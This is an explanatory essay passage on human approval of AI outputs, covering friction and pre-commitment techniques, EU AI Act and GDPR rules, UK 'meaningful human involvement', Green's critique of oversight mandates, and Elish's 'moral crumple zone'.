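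Staff may reasonably dislike this. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. An approver who will lose her job if she misses a fault has good reason to reject every plan that looks unusual, so the company would also have to track her false alarms.

### Waiting, and writing it down first

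To make the approver think before she clicks, a company can disable the "approve" button for a minute or ask her a question, such as what assumption her approval depends on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several kinds of deliberate friction, based mostly on earlier research on decision-making, but they don't test them on people who oversee agents. They also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

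A delay can help the engineer who knows databases but approves thirty plans a day, provided he spends it reading and not answering email. The manager gains nothing from another minute with page 87. A 30-second delay on each of 100 prompts a day adds up to 50 minutes, so a company would do better to keep delays for a few actions that are hard to undo.

Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's answer requires more of the approver. The engineer might list the steps where a migration is most likely to lose data, then open the plan and check those steps. This makes it harder for him to approve without looking, and the AI's account can't influence a list he has already written. It works only if he knows enough to write the list and has time to compare it with the plan.

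The manager couldn't write that list, but she could write down what should be true on Monday morning. Every customer who had a policy on Friday should still have it, payments should be unchanged, and staff should be able to find each policy by name. She could write this before seeing the AI's summary, and an engineer could turn it into tests. She might have left out something important, but the tests would have caught the missing policies.

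## What the law asks of a human approver, and who is blamed

A company can usually choose whether a person must approve an AI system's work. But for some decisions about people, the law requires human oversight, or gives those people extra rights if no human was meaningfully involved.

Suppose the insurance company also uses an AI system to assess life insurance applications. The system recommends refusing one applicant, and a reviewer has to confirm the refusal. He has read the system's manual, opens every file, and is free to overrule the system. But it compares hundreds of details from medical records, and he can't tell whether it is right about this applicant.

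The laws discussed here don't cover most of the approvals described so far, because a pull request or a migration plan isn't a decision about a particular person, even if it later affects thousands of people.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and pricing life insurance. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

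The reviewer could meet most of these requirements. He knows the system's general limits, has been warned about automation bias, and can overrule or stop the system. He can even interpret the output in one sense, because he knows that a score of 80 predicts a high risk of early death. But the list does not clearly require him to be able to judge whether this applicant's risk really is high.

A court might still decide that he doesn't oversee the system "effectively". Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence. That could mean competence to operate the system or competence to judge its output, and the difference would matter a lot.

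Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Someone who couldn't compare the faces would not count as one of the two. The rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

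The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. In the trial of physicians recently trained in AI, bad advice still lowered their scores, so awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and context. A provider that warns of the bias in its manual still can't give reviewers more time for each file.

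Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that their staff understand it well enough.

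### Strong reliance on a score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office says the safeguards include the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

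Regulators anticipated that an organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. According to an ICO summary of their guidance, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. The insurance reviewer has the authority but can't really weigh up the recommendation, so the refusal would probably count as solely automated even though he approved it.

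In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise borrowers could have lost their protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender couldn't have explained the score.

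The ruling concerned a score passed between two companies, but its reasoning counts against the reviewer too. He presumably relies heavily on the AI, since he has little else on which to base a decision. But heavy reliance is hard for an outsider to detect. A medical expert who examines every file and someone who never opens one might both agree with an excellent system 98 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to find out what each of them does when the system is wrong.

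The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, which were not yet law when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. An organisation can now make most solely automated decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

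The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A company that uses such data for a solely automated decision generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. The insurance company would avoid these conditions if the reviewer's involvement counted as meaningful, so it has a reason to overstate his role.

Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a human can really influence the decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 to mean that the human should understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge it. The reviewer would fail that test. This is the clearest answer under any of the three laws, but it comes from guidance, and the consultation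 on the draft closed only in May. The guidance will inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can also decide, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of review count as meaningful.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to their decisions if a human being has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the reviewer would pass the test without opening the file.

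Failing the ordinary British test doesn't make his approval unlawful. The company can leave him in place, but it has to treat the decision as automated and offer the safeguards. These could help applicants more than his review does. In an invented example, the system wrongly refuses 50 people and he notices 7 of the mistakes. If 20 of the 50 contested the decision and a medical expert corrected 15 of those cases, the right to contest would help about twice as many people as his review. The company can offer both, but it doesn't have to offer the right to contest if his review counts as meaningful involvement.

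Organisations often classify their systems in ways that put them outside the rules. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making, partly because many call their systems "decision support". It also cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment.

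### What effective oversight needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) considers when oversight improves outcomes, but does not interpret the law. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to understand and evaluate the decision, the agency to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

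The insurance reviewer has the first, third and fourth. The information is on his screen, but he can't use it to evaluate the decision. The EDPS adds that effective oversight may require expertise in the field, such as radiology for a system that reads medical scans.

Workload, poor training and management pressure can also stop staff from overruling a system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's group, but they were overworked and undertrained, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt programme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, the EDPS judges that staff in theory had the power and understanding to overrule the system. But management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy,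 so better training in reading the notices would have helped little.

Even skilled staff with the power to refuse may protect the wrong interests. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

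### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make things worse. People mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, but the requirement makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because officials can answer objections by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

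A requirement for human review can do more to help an agency justify buying a flawed system than to protect the people the system affects. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a system that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudulent. The error rate might be enough to stop the purchase if no one reviewed the flags, but with human review in place, the agency can say that caseworkers will catch the errors, and it may never test whether they do.

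Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises his proposal as a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which a system would be justified and evaluated, then put to democratic review and approval. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If caseworkers in a trial rejected only 12 of 40 wrong recommendations, the agency couldn't rely on them to catch the algorithm's errors.

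This would expose incapacity before it harmed anyone, but testing takes time and money, and a small agency might give up a useful system because it couldn't afford the trial. Governments also rarely demand such proof for decisions that people make without an algorithm, even though those decisions can be worse. The public or its representatives may be no better than the caseworkers at judging an algorithm, but they would have an easier task, since most people can understand a result like "caseworkers missed 28 of 40 errors."

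### What a human can still do

Green's argument is a stronger reason to stop counting untested approvals as protection than to remove the human, who can be useful without being able to judge every output.

A reviewer who can't evaluate an AI's decision can still hear complaints about it. The reviewer can't tell whether the AI weighed an applicant's medical history correctly, but if the applicant says the heart operation in the file was his cousin's, the reviewer can check the name on the hospital letter. People often know facts about themselves that the system got wrong, and they have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Complaints help only if people know about the decision and can reach someone who can change it.

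A named decision-maker also gives an applicant or a court someone to question. Authorising a decision is a separate job from checking it, and an approver who knows she will have to explain a refusal may ask for better evidence before she signs.

The power to stop the system can also help when it fails in ways the reviewer can't diagnose. If the system normally refuses one applicant in ten but has refused half of them since Monday, he can switch it off and call an engineer. But he would probably not notice a system that was steadily wrong about 5 per cent of people.

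### The moral crumple zone

Having a named decision-maker makes it easy to blame that person for failures they could hardly have prevented. In a car, the crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having little control over the system. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she points out that a car's crumple zone shields the driver, whereas this kind shields the technology and leaves the person working closest to it to bear the cost.

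One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They failed to recognise that the plane had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The plane crashed into the Atlantic a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

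The pilots made serious mistakes, but their training had not adequately prepared them to handle such a situation without automated help. Elish argues that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, which was the role the automation left the pilots. If the explanation stops at "pilot error", airlines and manufacturers have less reason to change the training or the cockpit.

The person blamed may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while, according to investigators, its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She could have braked, so this was largely inattention. But investigators found that Uber's system didn't do enough to make sure drivers watched the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

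When the missing insurance policies come to light, the log will show that the manager approved the migration. Her company could discipline her and keep the same procedure. The EDPS recommends investigating the design of the oversight instead of just asking why the operator didn't stop the failure. For example, the company could give ten other managers the same plan, summary and time to decide. If none of them finds the fault on page 87, replacing the manager won't prevent the next failure.

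The test could give a different result for the database engineer. If most engineers reviewing thirty plans a day would have found the error, he was probably careless. If they would have found it only when reviewing five a day, the company's schedule is a large part of the cause.

Fear of blame can also affect what people approve. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system in case it turns out to have been right. If the manager follows the AI and the plan fails, she can say that she trusted a system her company chose, but if she rejects a sound plan, she alone is responsible for the delay. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, so a company can't pass them on to her by naming her as the overseer. It can still dismiss her for an approval that followed the company's own procedure.
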